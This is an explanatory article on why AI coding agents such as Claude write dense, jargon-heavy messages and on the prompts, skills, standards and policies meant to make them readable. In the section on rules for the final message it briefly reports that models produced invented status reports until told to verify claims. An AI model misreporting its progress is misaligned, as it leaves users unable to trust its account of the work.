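Instructions can encourage a phrase without containing it, though. The researchers used a public collection of 256,000 answers, whose makers had randomly assigned the models instructions to be helpful, honest, truthful and so on. Models used "rather than" more often when told to be honest, perhaps because they followed the instruction by saying what they were not claiming. A developer's request for precision or technical judgement might similarly encourage engineering metaphors, but nobody appears to have tested this.

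Watermarking hides a statistical signal in a model's choice of words so that software can recognise the text later. In late August 2026, Gruber wrote that Anthropic was planning to use Google's method, which Google says makes different answers to the same prompt somewhat more alike. It could add to the repetition in future, but it can't explain complaints from April either.

### The case for learning the vocabulary

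In the University of Waterloo interview, Yuntian Deng defends Claude's word choices. He says he looked up expressions he had noticed in its writing and found that many already existed in technical fields he didn't know well. He admires Claude's ability to draw on exact terms from more fields than any one person could know, and he thinks the words are worth learning.

He is right about words that keep one meaning, such as "gated on". "Byte-identical" takes a minute to learn and is more exact than "the same". A programmer who reads agents' messages every day will soon find both terms useful.

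The range Deng admires is also a problem for readers. A term from electrical engineering is exact for electrical engineers, but a message that borrows from five fields may have no reader who knows all five. People can also learn a word only if writers use it consistently. Someone who has seen "load-bearing" applied to a wall, a paragraph and a fictional character can tell that Claude thinks all three matter, but not why.

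### People who start talking like Claude

Deng says he now catches himself calling things "byte-identical" or "[something]-gated". Other programmers tell similar stories, and some say they reword their own sentences so colleagues won't think Claude wrote them. The Spanish report on "claudés" describes the same habit.

Words typical of AI have become more common in writing, but the measurements mostly cover the older vocabulary. Pew Research Center counted a list of such words, including "additionally", "boasts" and "vibrant", in 490,000 English web pages. Their frequency rose from 11.9 per 10,000 words in January 2023 to 28.2 in July 2025, then fell to 26.0 in January 2026. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) reports that Juzek compared text from GPT-4.1 with news writing in 34 languages and found that the words the model overused had become more frequent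 over time in 26 of them.

Models may have written some of the web pages and news stories, so these figures can't show that people have changed how they write. Unscripted speech is better evidence. Juzek and colleagues cite two studies that found AI-associated words becoming more common there too, but they consider the cause unsettled. Juzek and Ward add that almost all the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots arrived, so some of the increase would probably have happened anyway.

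The evidence that people are adopting "load-bearing", "seam" and "gated on" is still anecdotal. A fair count could compare recordings of programmers' talks and podcasts from before and after April 2026, using talks by people in other professions as a control.

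## What developers tell their models about writing

A developer can change how a model writes by giving it new instructions or retraining it. Instructions are text in the context window, so they take effect immediately, and anyone who controls the prompt can edit them. Retraining changes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), which users can't do. In *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, Hallie (2026) explains that picking a model means picking a fixed set of weights. Context can steer the model without changing its knowledge or abilities.

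Outsiders can study instructions more easily than training, because developers print many of them in public guides.

### Two ways to obey "be concise"

Claude Code's system prompt used to limit the comments Claude wrote in code, which are notes in ordinary English for the next programmer. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Claude was to write no comments by default and to keep any it did write to "one short line max". Such a limit doesn't help the model decide what to do with an explanation that needs two lines.

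Suppose an office asks a coding agent why its nightly backups are empty. The agent finds that one backup crashed and left behind a lock, a marker file that means "a backup is running". On the next three nights, the backup script found the marker and copied nothing. The agent could report this briefly in two ways:

- "The backups for 3, 4 and 5 March are empty."
- "Stale lock → skip → 3 empty archives."

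The first leaves out the cause, while the second mentions it but drops the words that would explain it. Both are concise, but the second is shorter, so it better satisfies an instruction simply to use fewer words.

Anthropic makes the same distinction in its guide to Fable 5. Without instructions, the model can explain causes at length, survey options it won't pursue and write heavily structured descriptions of pull requests. Anthropic suggests telling it to start with the result, to leave out "details that don't change what the reader would do next", and not to save space with fragments, abbreviations, arrow chains or jargon. If the model can't be both readable and concise, it should put readability first.

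Different readers need different information to decide what to do next. An office manager needs to know which nights' backups are missing, while the programmer who maintains the backup script also needs to know the cause. Anthropic therefore recommends that users tell the model what larger task they are working on, who it is for and what those people need.

Anthropic's chat apps have a brevity rule too. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared the apps' published prompts for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. In the newer prompt, Anthropic asks for "focused, brief, and concise" responses, which a model could produce either by leaving things out or by compressing its prose. Anthropic also asks for brief caveats, and for a high-level summary unless the person wants depth. Following those two instructions mostly means leaving things out, although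 a high-level summary can still be full of undefined terms.

A model can also leave out too much. In 2025, Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 4.5 as more concise than earlier models and warned that it might skip detailed summaries. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* now has the same warning for its latest models in general and includes a line developers can add to ask for a quick summary after each task.

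### Rules for the final message

Fable 5 can write dense messages after working for a long time, so Anthropic offers developers three paragraphs to add to the agent's instructions. Almost every clause addresses a fault that users complain about.

| What Anthropic asks for | Fault it targets |
|---|---|
| Keep terse notes between tool calls, and write the summary for someone who saw none of them | Working shorthand in the final message |
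| Open with one sentence on the outcome, then give the supporting detail | No main point |
| Explain the one or two things you need from the user as if they were new | A request buried among the findings |
| Leave behind the vocabulary of the task, or introduce it again | Undefined labels |
| Write complete sentences without arrow chains | Fragments |
| Spell out terms | Abbreviations |
| Avoid compounds stacked with hyphens | Stacked nouns |
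| Give each file, commit or flag its own plain-language clause | Names that mean nothing without the code |
| If you can't be both short and clear, be clear | Brevity by compression |

A commit is a saved change to a program, usually identified by a string of letters and digits. The addendum covers all the common complaints except metaphors.

Here is how the backup agent might report its work without the addendum:

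> Root cause: stale lock → skip path → 0-byte archive, exit 0. Case-2 nights (3) unrecoverable from NAS-A. Lock-age guard landed in rotate.sh (a41f9c2), tests green. NAS-B restore-verify blocked on creds.

With the addendum, it might write:

> The backups for 3, 4 and 5 March are empty. I've fixed the fault, so tonight's backup should work. Your second backup drive may still hold good copies of those three nights, but I need its password to check.
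>
> A backup that crashed on 2 March left behind a marker file meaning "a backup is running". On the next three nights, the backup script found the marker, copied nothing and still reported success. The script now ignores a marker that is more than 12 hours old, and the change passed its tests.

The request for a password, which came last in the first version as "creds", now comes straight after the outcome. "Exit 0", the code a program uses to report success, has become "still reported success". The commit's identifier is gone because the office manager has no use for it. The dates weren't in the first version. The agent had to take them from its context window, so an editor with only the first version couldn't have written the second.

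The rewrite has 92 words instead of 29, and Anthropic's last clause allows for the extra length. The manager may not need the second paragraph. Under the addendum, the model should include supporting detail, but under the brevity rule it should cut anything that doesn't affect what the manager does next, so a developer who uses both leaves the model some room to decide.

To keep reports accurate, Anthropic also tells the model to check each claim against the result of a tool call before reporting progress. In Anthropic's tests, this nearly eliminated invented status reports. It should also stop an agent from calling two files "byte-identical" without comparing them. But this doesn't make the reports clearer, so "Case-2 nights (3) unrecoverable" could pass the check and still confuse the manager.

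### Telling the agent what the user has seen

The addendum works only if the model has information about what its reader has missed, which depends partly on the software around it. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, the model's short notes between tool calls reach the developer's program in separate blocks, which are empty under the default setting. The agent may therefore have explained a term in a note the user never saw.

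Many programs also hide command output from the user, so Claude may run a command to "show" the user something they can't see. Anthropic suggests adding a note after each hidden result to tell Claude that only it can see the output and that its reply must include anything the user needs. Claude couldn't otherwise learn this from the conversation.

Fable 5.1 also writes fewer progress updates than Fable 5, especially at high effort and during long chains of tool calls. Sometimes its final message covers only the last step. Anthropic attributes part of the problem to old prompts. Some earlier models reported so often that developers told them to save their findings for the end, and the same instruction can make Fable 5.1 report too little. Anthropic advises removing that instruction first. If that isn't enough, developers can ask for a line before the work starts, brief updates during it and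 a final recap that makes sense on its own.

An explanation can also disappear from the agent's own context window when a conversation gets too long and the software replaces it with a summary. Anthropic suggests telling the model to keep names and exact wording in the summary, but says it may reduce its own explanations to their conclusions. The summary could then keep a label such as "case 2" without its explanation, and the agent would have trouble explaining the label to the user again. Anthropic doesn't report this happening, but its suggested instruction doesn't require definitions of invented labels.

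These problems continued with the next model. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* covers both progress updates and final reports. Anthropic's general guide adds that Fable 5.2 sometimes writes few updates and may start work without saying what it will do. Anthropic recommends asking for an opening line and regular updates. Users who read them can learn a new term when it first comes up.

### "Mannered prose"

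Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 uses little unexplained jargon and few stock phrases, but that its prose is sometimes denser than Fable 5's, with longer sentences and fewer paragraph breaks. Anthropic suggests addressing this with a paragraph about "mannered prose", which it defines as metaphor and flourish in place of direct statement.

Anthropic tells its model to replace a metaphor with a literal phrase whenever one exists. For example, the model should write "a parameter worth varying" instead of "a dial worth turning", and should say that a point still matters, not that it "earns its keep". Anthropic's reasons are that metaphors make readers work harder so that the writer can show off, and that they bring in associations the writer didn't choose.

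This instruction covers the fault missing from the Fable 5 addendum, but it doesn't fit Anthropic's description of Fable 5.1 very well. It doesn't mention sentence length or paragraph breaks, so a very long sentence made of literal phrases would satisfy it. Literal wording isn't always plain either, since "a parameter worth varying" is clearer than the dial metaphor only to someone who knows what a parameter is.

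DAIR.AI Academy's *Write better with Claude Fable 5.1* argues that the paragraph works better than "be concise" because it identifies what to remove and what to replace it with. The tutorial gives an example written for users of a budgeting app, in which automatic imports give a budget "a clearer runway" and typing in expenses is "a path you can continue to walk". The corrected version says that imports can save time and that users can still enter expenses by hand.

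The new version is much better, although it is only two words shorter. Writing it also required deciding what "clearer runway" meant. In the tutorial, the phrase becomes saved time, but it could just as well mean that users will see further ahead in their budgets. A model that wrote the metaphor without a definite meaning has to invent one when it removes the metaphor.

Anthropic reports that a much shorter instruction, "Please remove all mannered prose", also tends to work, so detailed definitions may matter less than the tutorial suggests. Fable 5.1 can apparently identify mannered prose without being given a definition. "Be concise" is a poor instruction because a model can follow it perfectly and still write "Stale lock → skip".

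The chat apps' prompt for Fable 5.1 instead bans the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Anthropic's reason is that Claude is honest by default and that such words sound disingenuous. The ban targets stock phrases, but Claude could follow it and still use a similar word, such as "frankly".

To ban a phrase, a developer has to put it in the context window, which might prompt the model to use it. Willison noticed a related effect with an example in the same prompt, in which Claude declines to draw Sonic the Hedgehog and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison made the same request, Fable 5.1 also offered the axolotl, in almost the same words. This doesn't show that quoting "earns its keep" makes Claude use it, because an example of what to write may have a stronger effect than an example of what to avoid. Still, Anthropic generally advises telling Claude what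 to do rather than what not to do.

### Cutting 80% of Claude Code's instructions

On 24 July 2026, Anthropic reported that it had removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5. It had found contradictory instructions in records of its staff's sessions. A single request might include instructions both to leave documentation "as appropriate" and to add no comments. Claude could usually work out what the user wanted, but doing so took more reasoning.

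Anthropic replaced its one-line limit on code comments, among other rules. The limit had been wrong for some users and for very complex code, but Anthropic had accepted that because older models wrote so many incorrect comments. Claude should now match the surrounding code's naming, phrasing and amount of commenting. It can therefore write a longer comment where one is needed, but in a project full of cryptic comments, its own may well be cryptic too.

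Anthropic found no measurable loss on its coding evaluations after the cut. These evaluations check the code, so they wouldn't detect if final messages had become harder to read. Verifiable-reward training has the same limitation. Anthropic also doesn't say what happened to the passage on communicating with the user, which Claude Code had used for Fable 5 in June.

Outsiders can't easily find out what developers tell their models about writing. Willison notes that Anthropic publishes the prompts for its chat apps, though not the blocks it adds for particular features. It doesn't publish Claude Code's prompt, so users have to capture it themselves. In Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting*, one user found that the prompt for Claude Opus 4.8 had shrunk from 2,686 words to 830, or to 514 with the memory feature off. Fable 5's prompt was also shortened, but Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 still had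 2,094 words, including the instruction to write no comments. Two people using Claude Code on the same project may therefore get different writing rules if they choose different models.

A chat app's system prompt can contain a writing rule that is no longer needed. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) compares the formatting rules for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Fable 5 was told to use lists only if the user asked for them or they were essential for clarity, and to write reports and explanations in prose without bullet points. Fable 5.1 may use a list whenever it helps.

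Anthropic's guide says that earlier models used too many bullet points and too much bold type, so many developers wrote rules against them. Fable 5.1 tends to use too little formatting, and the old rules can stop it from using lists that a reader needs. A developer who wants clearer messages may do better to delete an old instruction than to add a new one.

### Settings for effort, length and delivery

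Claude's effort setting has five levels on Fable 5.1, from low to max. Hallie explains that the setting affects how long Claude thinks, how many files it reads, how many tools it uses and how many steps it takes before checking back with the user.

This probably explains why the effort setting is a poor way to shorten a message. Anthropic warns that Opus 5's answers can run long and that lowering the effort doesn't reliably shorten them, and it advises developers to ask for conciseness explicitly. It doesn't give a reason in that passage, but an agent that does less work, reading five files instead of fifty, can still write two pages about those five.

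The effect of effort level also differs between models. Anthropic says that Fable 5 elaborates more at higher effort, so lowering it may help with that model. Fable 5.1 gives fewer progress updates at higher effort. The same level name also stands for different amounts of thinking in different models.

A developer can also set a hard limit on tokens, but it covers private reasoning and the reply together, and the response stops when it reaches the limit. If that happens partway through a final message, the user may not see a request for a decision.

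OpenAI has separate settings for effort and length. In principle, this solves the problem with Opus 5, because a developer can ask for thorough work and a short report. *Using GPT-5.2* describes a verbosity setting that gives the model a general range of tokens. Developers and users can still adjust the length within that range through their prompts.

A model can meet a token range, like an instruction to "be concise", either by leaving out content or by packing it into fewer words. To find out which it does, one could run the same tasks at low and high verbosity and count the stacked nouns, rare word pairs and missing "thats" in the final messages. If the short messages had more of these per sentence, the setting would be making the language denser as well as the messages shorter.

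Anthropic's guide for Fable 5 describes another control, a send-to-user tool, for agents that work for a long time unattended. The agent calls the tool with a message, the developer's program displays that message exactly as written, and the agent carries on working. The tool is meant for things the user must see word for word, such as a draft, a set of figures or the answer to a question asked during the task. Fable 5 rarely uses it unless instructed to. The tool doesn't make the wording any plainer, but the office manager could get the request for the password while the agent is still working.

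### Ten times as many words for the same kind of work

The length of a message also depends heavily on which product the user chose. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,262 pull requests in which coding agents tried to make software faster. The median description was 39 words long for OpenAI's Codex and 393 for GitHub's Copilot agent. The researchers found that each agent follows its own template, which sets the length and layout. Two Copilot descriptions, for unrelated changes to different projects, had 477 and 480 words, with seven headings and fifteen bullet points each.

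Projects show no preference for short descriptions when each agent's pull requests are compared only with each other. Across all agents, the median description was 97 words in accepted pull requests and 271 in rejected ones. This is because Codex writes short descriptions and projects accepted 73% of its changes, compared with 50% of Copilot's.

Acceptance of a pull request is a poor measure of how readable its description is. Codex opens pull requests under its user's account, and that same user approved 81% of the accepted ones. These approvals usually took minutes and included no written review, so they don't show how closely the user read the description, if at all.

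The products use different models as well as different templates, and the study can't separate the effects of the two. A better test would run one model with both templates. The study also covers only pull requests meant to improve speed, and its data end in October 2025, before most of the complaints about dense writing. Only 60 of the pull requests came from Claude Code and 17 from Google's agent Jules, so the study is weak evidence about those products.

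Even so, a tenfold difference on one kind of task suggests that companies have a lot of control over how much their agents write. It doesn't show which length is better, since a 39-word description can be clear to a colleague who knows the code and a 393-word one can be repetitive.

### What developers say about training for clarity

Developers have said much less in public about training models to write clearly than about prompting them to, and they mostly describe the result of the training. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 has little unexplained jargon. This suggests an improvement on Fable 5, which needed an addendum to keep its own vocabulary out of final messages. OpenAI says that GPT-5.5 often gives "warmer, more readable answers" with less prompting. Either improvement could come from new human ratings, different length penalties or better examples to learn from, but the companies don't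 say which.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* doesn't mention training for clear writing either, although it quotes two customers who praise the model's clarity. One calls its responses "clearer and more concise" than those of Opus 4.8, and the other says it explains its reasoning more clearly than any other model they have used. Anthropic chose which customers to quote, and it warns in its prompting guide that Opus 5's answers can run long.

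Anthropic's Jackson Kernion was more candid when he admitted that the models had written worse after Opus 4.6.

The best evidence that retraining helps comes from outside the company. In Clark and colleagues' coding sessions, Opus 5.5 wrote more plainly than Opus 5 with the same system prompt, so better instructions can't explain the difference. Retraining also helps people who never edit a prompt, whereas the addendum for final messages helps only people who use agents whose developers have added it.

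## Plain-language skills, controlled languages and translators

Users can add their own instructions to the developer's, have a program check the agent's messages, or have a model rewrite them.

### How a user's rule reaches the agent

Many coding agents read a project file at the start of each session. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, and several other agents read AGENTS.md. A team can store the file with its code, so one writing rule covers everyone who uses the agent on that project. According to mcp.directory, Claude Code places the file in the context window as a user message, after the system prompt. After three hours of work, the rule may be two lines among many thousands, and most of the later text may be the agent's own shorthand.

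Claude Code also has output styles, which change the system prompt. mcp.directory ranks them above CLAUDE.md for tone because the model reads them earlier, but the evidence is one Reddit user's remark that they seem to help. The same user pointed out that Claude Code's default instructions already told Claude not to use shorthand, so putting an instruction in the system prompt evidently isn't enough. An output style can also remove too much, because Claude Code drops its own rules on limiting and checking its work unless the user sets "keep-coding-instructions" to true.

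An agent at first sees only a short description of each skill, and it loads the full file when the description matches its task. This saves space in the context window, but an agent that has just fixed a bug may not treat its final message as a writing task, in which case a skill for "documentation" won't load.

A checker examines text after it is written. In Claude Code, a user can have a script or a fast model check each reply. If the reply fails, Claude receives the reason and tries again, up to eight times in a row. The Reddit user who found "IV" all over an app wrote rules for ast-grep, a code search tool, to reject such terms. But a checker can only reject what it can detect. When mcp.directory banned "blast radius", Claude wrote "impact surface" instead.

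Finally, a model can rewrite the message. An agent that rewrites its own message in the same session can look up what its labels meant. mcp.directory first asks Claude which parts are hard to follow and which terms are undefined, then asks for a new version. A separate model that receives only the message has to guess. PostHog's *Writing simplified technical English*, a skill from a maker of analytics software, has the agent apply its rules from the first draft instead of cleaning up afterwards. That is probably safer, because a dense draft may already lack a fact that nobody will notice is missing during the rewrite.

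### Simple words, full sentences or caveman

One user told an agent to speak clearly in simple language and found that the answers lost too many details. The user got better results by telling the agent to identify what each pronoun refers to and to supply any context the reader might lack. To save typing, the user later asked it to remove "deictic" language, meaning words such as "this" and "there" whose meaning depends on the situation.

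An agent can obey "use simple language" by leaving out whatever is hard to put simply, but explaining what "it" refers to requires adding words. The user reads the expanded version while agents keep working from the original, so a mistake in the expanded version doesn't carry over into their work.

mcp.directory had a different problem with "write simply". Claude started explaining what an API is in an article for software developers, who all know. The site's newer rule is to define any "non-dictionary term" on first use, in 12 words or fewer. This would catch "initialVerification" and "IV", but "gate", "seam" and "study" are in every dictionary, and an agent can use any of them as an undefined label.

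Mike Caulfield, who is known for teaching people to check what they read online, has a skill called "jamesian" for making agents write fuller and more complex sentences. The name presumably refers to Henry James, a novelist known for long sentences. Complex sentences can help with difficult prose because they need words such as "because", "although" and "until", which compressed prose leaves out. To turn "Stale lock → skip → 3 empty archives" into one full sentence, the agent has to decide what each arrow means. It also has to keep subjects close to their verbs, or the longer sentence will be hard to read too.

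The "caveman" skill has the opposite aim, which is to save tokens. The agent drops articles, pleasantries and hedges, and may write in fragments. Klema Skills, a site that hosts a copy, shows three levels of the style with an explanation of connection pooling, in which a program keeps its connections to a database open and reuses them:

| Level | Answer |
|---|---|
| Lite | "Connection pooling reuses open connections instead of creating new ones per request." |
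| Full | "Pool reuse open DB connections. No new connection per request." |
| Ultra | "Pool = reuse DB conn. Skip handshake → fast under load." |

The lite level produces good plain English for a programmer. At the ultra level, the agent abbreviates words, drops conjunctions and uses arrows to show cause. These habits make up much of what Anthropic tells Fable 5 to keep out of its final messages.

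Removing hedges can also change the meaning. In one of the skill's examples, a sentence about what has "likely caused" a problem becomes "Bug in auth middleware," which presents a probable cause as certain.

The skill has sensible exceptions. The agent goes back to normal English for security warnings, irreversible actions, steps that a reader could take in the wrong order, and when the user repeats a question. It also writes commits and pull requests normally. Whoever wrote these exceptions evidently didn't trust the style where a misunderstanding could do harm or where colleagues have to read the text. But the agent has to notice an ambiguity before it can switch to normal English, which is hard when the definition of "B" is still in its context window.

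Caveman may be a reasonable choice for people who will read the code anyway. A developer in Spatie's *Claude Talk Small. Code Still Big* liked it for small changes but still wanted normal explanations for complicated ones. The developer estimated that it cut token use on coding tasks by only 5% to 20%, because most of an agent's tokens go to files and code.

### English for aircraft mechanics

Some users have their agents write in ASD-STE100 Simplified Technical English (STE), a controlled language that restricts English vocabulary and grammar. According to MoltChat Agent Commons' *asd-ste100 skill (Simplified Technical English)*, Matt Pocock and levelsio, two programmers with large followings, posted about the one-line CLAUDE.md rule "always talk in ASD-STE100".

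The language comes from aircraft maintenance. *Frequently Asked Questions*, published by ASD, the European aerospace and defence association that owns the standard, traces it to a request from European airlines in 1979. Boeing wrote its manuals in American English, Hawker Siddeley wrote in British English, and the writers at Fokker and the early Airbus companies were not native speakers. Many airlines had to translate parts of the manuals for their mechanics, and a misread instruction could cause an accident. The first version appeared in 1986, and ASD published the current one, Issue 9, in January 2025.

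Simplified Technical English (STE) has 53 writing rules and a dictionary with about 900 approved words, most of them limited to one meaning and one part of speech. Writers use "start" instead of "begin", "commence" or "initiate". "Fall" means only to move down by gravity, so writers can't use it for prices. "Check" is only a noun, so they write "do a check of the valve" instead of "check the valve". The dictionary also lists about 1,200 unapproved words, with alternatives. Writers can add the technical nouns and verbs of their own field.

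*Simple English*, a public skill by AminBlg, paraphrases the rules for software. Several of the rules address the sentence patterns that Clark and colleagues counted, although the industry began working on them more than forty years earlier.

| Pattern | STE rule |
|---|---|
| Stacked nouns | Use no more than three words in a multi-word noun |
| Verbs made from nouns | Don't use a technical noun as a verb |
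| Relative clauses without "that" | Keep "that" and the articles, and don't drop words to shorten a sentence |
| Verbs for living things with inanimate subjects | Use an approved word only in its approved meaning |
| Long dependencies | Stop at 20 words in an instruction and 25 in a description |

Some agents could get around the limit on nouns. STE counts a hyphenated word as one, so "connection-pool timeout-configuration value" has only three words.

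Suppose a library asks an agent why borrowers get overdue notices for books they have already returned. The agent reports:

> Overdue false positives traced to stale loan-cache reads. Notice job now gated on live lookup, 14 tests green. May also explain the April reservation-loss reports. 212 March fines should probably be voided, pending sign-off.

Under the main STE rules, this could become:

> The program sent overdue notices for books that borrowers had returned on time because it used an old copy of the loan list. It now reads the current list before it sends a notice, and the change passed 14 tests. The old copy may also have caused the loss of reservations in April. The library charged 212 incorrect fines in March. If you agree, I will cancel them.

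The new version has 70 words instead of 34, but a librarian with basic English can follow it. It drops "stale loan-cache reads" and "gated on", and replaces "pending sign-off" with an offer that the librarian can accept.

It is also choppy. The rule of one new fact per sentence puts the wrong notices and their cause in separate sentences, so the reader has to work out that the old copy caused them. "Because" could have joined the two facts in one sentence of no more than 25 words.

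The rules also make it harder to express doubt. STE bans "should", "may", "might" and "could", and AminBlg's list of replacements turns "may" into "can". An agent that applied the list mechanically would write that the old copy "can cause the loss of reservations". That describes what the fault can do, but the agent meant to express a suspicion about what happened in April. The phrase "it is possible that" keeps the suspicion, but the agent's opinion that the fines should probably go has disappeared.

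The strict STE dictionary excludes "run", "execute" and "delete", so an agent would have to write "operate" a script and "erase" a file. AminBlg therefore applies only the structural rules by default and keeps words such as "webhook" and "idempotent". It applies the full vocabulary when the user asks for STE by name.

The one-line rule in CLAUDE.md is also weak because it depends on the model recalling the standard correctly. When AminBlg tested an agent without the skill, the agent cited "Rule 3.1: short sentences", but Rule 3.1 is about verb forms. skills.sh's *STE* lists a skill that uses a script to check words against the dictionary, because a model will treat unapproved words such as "ensure" as approved. ASD endorses no tool, and it recommends that writers have advanced English and good knowledge of the equipment. It doesn't intend STE for correspondence, and an agent's final message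 is partly a letter to a colleague as well as a technical document.

STE also does little about a missing main point. In the library's report, the decision about the fines comes last, and no rule on words or sentence length would move it up. woosal1337's *asd-ste100* adds a second set of rules for the order of a reply, because a text can pass the checker and still not give the reader the answer until paragraph four. AminBlg's skill has changed in a similar direction. By the time skills.sh listed it in *Simple English* (2026), with 13,500 installations, it had separate rules for documents and chat replies and was meant for a smart reader outside the writer's field.

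### What ISO 24495-1 would require

The International Organization for Standardization's *Plain language* (ISO 24495-1, 2023) defines plain language by what readers can do with it rather than by the words it uses. The communication must be so clear that the intended readers can easily find what they need, understand it and use it. The standard's four principles are that the information should be relevant, findable, understandable and usable.

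The writer begins by working out who will read the text, why, and under what conditions. At the library, the reader is probably a manager at a busy desk who has to decide about the fines. The most important message normally goes first, and information that only some readers need comes later or stands apart. If two groups of readers need different things, the main audience has priority. The agent might then write:

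> Do you want me to cancel 212 fines? The library charged them in March for books that borrowers had returned on time. I've fixed the fault, which may also explain the reservations that went missing in April.

The old copy of the loan list and the 14 tests can go in a separate note for whoever maintains the software. This version breaks several STE rules by using a contraction, "may" and "had returned", but it is easier to act on. The writer must not hide anything the reader needs, so the agent can't leave out the April reservations just to be brief.

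ISO distinguishes plain language from easy language, which is for people who have difficulty reading. When Claude explained "API" to developers, its writing was closer to easy language, which they didn't need.

The standard also judges a text by how well readers can use it, and not by readability formulas. mcp.directory recommends one of these formulas, Flesch Reading Ease, and advises users to set Claude a target of 60 to 70:

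score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

A higher score is supposed to mean easier text. The message that baffled the owner of the online shop, "B gated on the flag", has five words and six syllables, so it scores 100. "I've written a fix, but it stays off until you turn on the setting" has 14 words and 17 syllables, and scores 90. The formula gives the message nobody could use a higher score because "B" is as short as a word can be.

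ISO's alternative is to test the text on readers, which it considers the only way to be sure they can use it. An agent can't do that for every message, but a team could show ten old messages to people who received similar ones, ask what they would do next, and use their wrong answers to revise its project file.

### Projects that want a person's own words

Several open-source projects now have rules about the text that accompanies AI-made changes. Most of them require a person to write it.

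The *LLM/"AI" Development Policy* of Jellyfin, a media-server project, bans model output from issues, comments and pull request descriptions. Contributors have to explain in their own words what they are changing and why, and moderators close or delete anything that breaks the rule. People who struggle with English may use a model to translate if they disclose it and, where possible, also post the original.

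web-platform-tests' *Policy for LLM (AI) Use*, which covers a shared collection of tests for web browsers, requires the person who opens a pull request to write its description. Contributors must label any AI text in a discussion and put it in a section that readers can fold away, or in a quotation if it is no longer than a paragraph.

The *AI contribution policy* of Graphite, a graphics editor, is the most bluntly worded. Descriptions and replies "must be written by you, not AI", and imperfect English is "better than AI babble". *Automated Code and AI*, the policy of the data-analysis library Ibis, forbids contributors to use a model to write their descriptions or changelogs, except for translation and grammar. Drupal, which makes software for running websites, is a little more lenient and lists descriptions that are "unreviewed AI output" among unacceptable uses.

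The Autoware Foundation's *AI contribution policy* comes closest to a readability rule. The foundation, which develops open-source software for self-driving vehicles, allows AI-written descriptions but wants contributors to trim them until they "say only what the reader needs". Contributors must disclose which tool they used and what they checked themselves, and they can't reply to a reviewer with only AI output. They must also ask themselves whether a colleague could review the work line by line without AI help and safely change it two years later.

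The foundation also includes a note telling AI agents to "keep generated text minimal". This has the same weakness as "be concise", since an agent can comply by compressing its text. Reviewers seem to worry more about length than compression. In a draft, the compiler team for the Rust programming language treats needlessly wordy descriptions as a warning sign, even when the contributor was trying to overcome a language barrier.

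Employers have made similar rules. On 8 July 2026, Willison quoted the programmer Kenton Varda, who had just banned his team from using AI to write change descriptions, including tickets. Varda found them "worse than useless" for reviewing because they repeated details anyone could see in the code and left out the broader explanation of what it was doing. Clay's *AI Writing Policy* applies to a whole software company. It covers all AI-written text that other people will see, and extends to the written materials that job candidates prepare for interviews.

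Banning AI-written descriptions doesn't guarantee readable ones, since programmers' own commit messages can be hard to read. But it makes it more likely that at least one person understood the change well enough to explain it, which is what Varda's reviewers were missing. A ban is hard to enforce because a contributor can reword a model's text and a reviewer can mistake stiff human writing for a model's.

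### What a translator can restore

Yuntian Deng's Claudish translator works on finished text. Deng built it with ProgramAsWeights, a system that turns a written description of a task into a small model for that task alone. Deng, Nie and Shieber (2026), in *Compile by Training*, describe how this works:

1. The developer writes a specification in ordinary English. For the translator from Claudish, it asks for direct English without redundant contrasts or structural metaphors, and with the same meaning.
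2. Two larger models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, invent pairs of inputs and outputs that fit the specification. The public service normally uses 2,400 different pairs, two-thirds of them from the smaller model.
3. The system trains an adapter, a relatively small set of extra weights, and attaches it to Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Qwen's own weights stay the same.
4. The system packs the adapter, the specification and a prompt into a file that the user can download.

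Training raises the probability that the small model assigns to the larger models' plain versions, so it learns to write similar ones and can also copy their mistakes.

Building such a model takes about a minute. *Program-as-Weights* (Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system that predicts the adapter in a few seconds, and the newer system starts from that prediction. Each adapter is about 23 megabytes, and all adapters share one copy of Qwen, which is about 430 megabytes. A laptop can run both without an internet connection, so a company can translate reports about confidential code without sending them to anyone.

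The translator's website completed 100,747 translations between 22 August and 2 September 2026, though some were from English into Claudish, presumably for fun. Deng and colleagues leave systematic user studies to future work.

A translator can work out anything that follows from general knowledge of the style, such as what "gated on" means. Deng's demo also includes a dictionary of such expressions, according to the University of Waterloo interview. A translator can also replace stock metaphors, put back missing articles and break up a stack of nouns whose grouping is obvious. For the library, it could plausibly turn "Notice job now gated on live lookup" into "The notice program now looks up the current data first."

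A translator can't restore what the message leaves out. "B gated on the flag" could describe the fix or the bug, and the translator has no basis for choosing because the words are the same in both cases. It can keep the ambiguity, as in "B depends on the flag", or pick one meaning and be wrong some of the time. Picking one is worse for the shop owner, because an unclear message would at least have prompted them to ask about "B".

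A larger translation model would guess better, but it would still have only the same five words to work from. To do more than guess, it needs access to the session, the code or the agent that wrote the message. A user who is still in the session is therefore better off asking the agent to explain. A translator is more useful for a month-old pull request whose session nobody kept, though the reader may still have to open the code to find out what "B" was.

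## Whether the remedies help readers

A team that gives its agents a plain-language rule will want to know whether their messages have become clearer. The quickest check is the Flesch formula. Take an invented final message, "Gate the seam on flag B. Repro holds. Ship." It has 9 words, 3 sentences and 10 syllables, so

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (9 ÷ 3) − 84.6 × (10 ÷ 9) ≈ 110

An AI agent's message that reads "Repro holds. Ship." scores above 90 on the Flesch reading ease scale, which counts as very easy. But a newcomer to the project can't understand it, and even the software's owner could misread it. A "repro" is a set of steps that reproduces a bug, so "Repro holds" could mean that the steps still trigger the bug, or that the fix still works when someone follows them. "Ship" could be advice to release the program or a report of what the agent is about to do. An owner who guesses wrong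 may release a program that still has the bug.

### What readability scores miss

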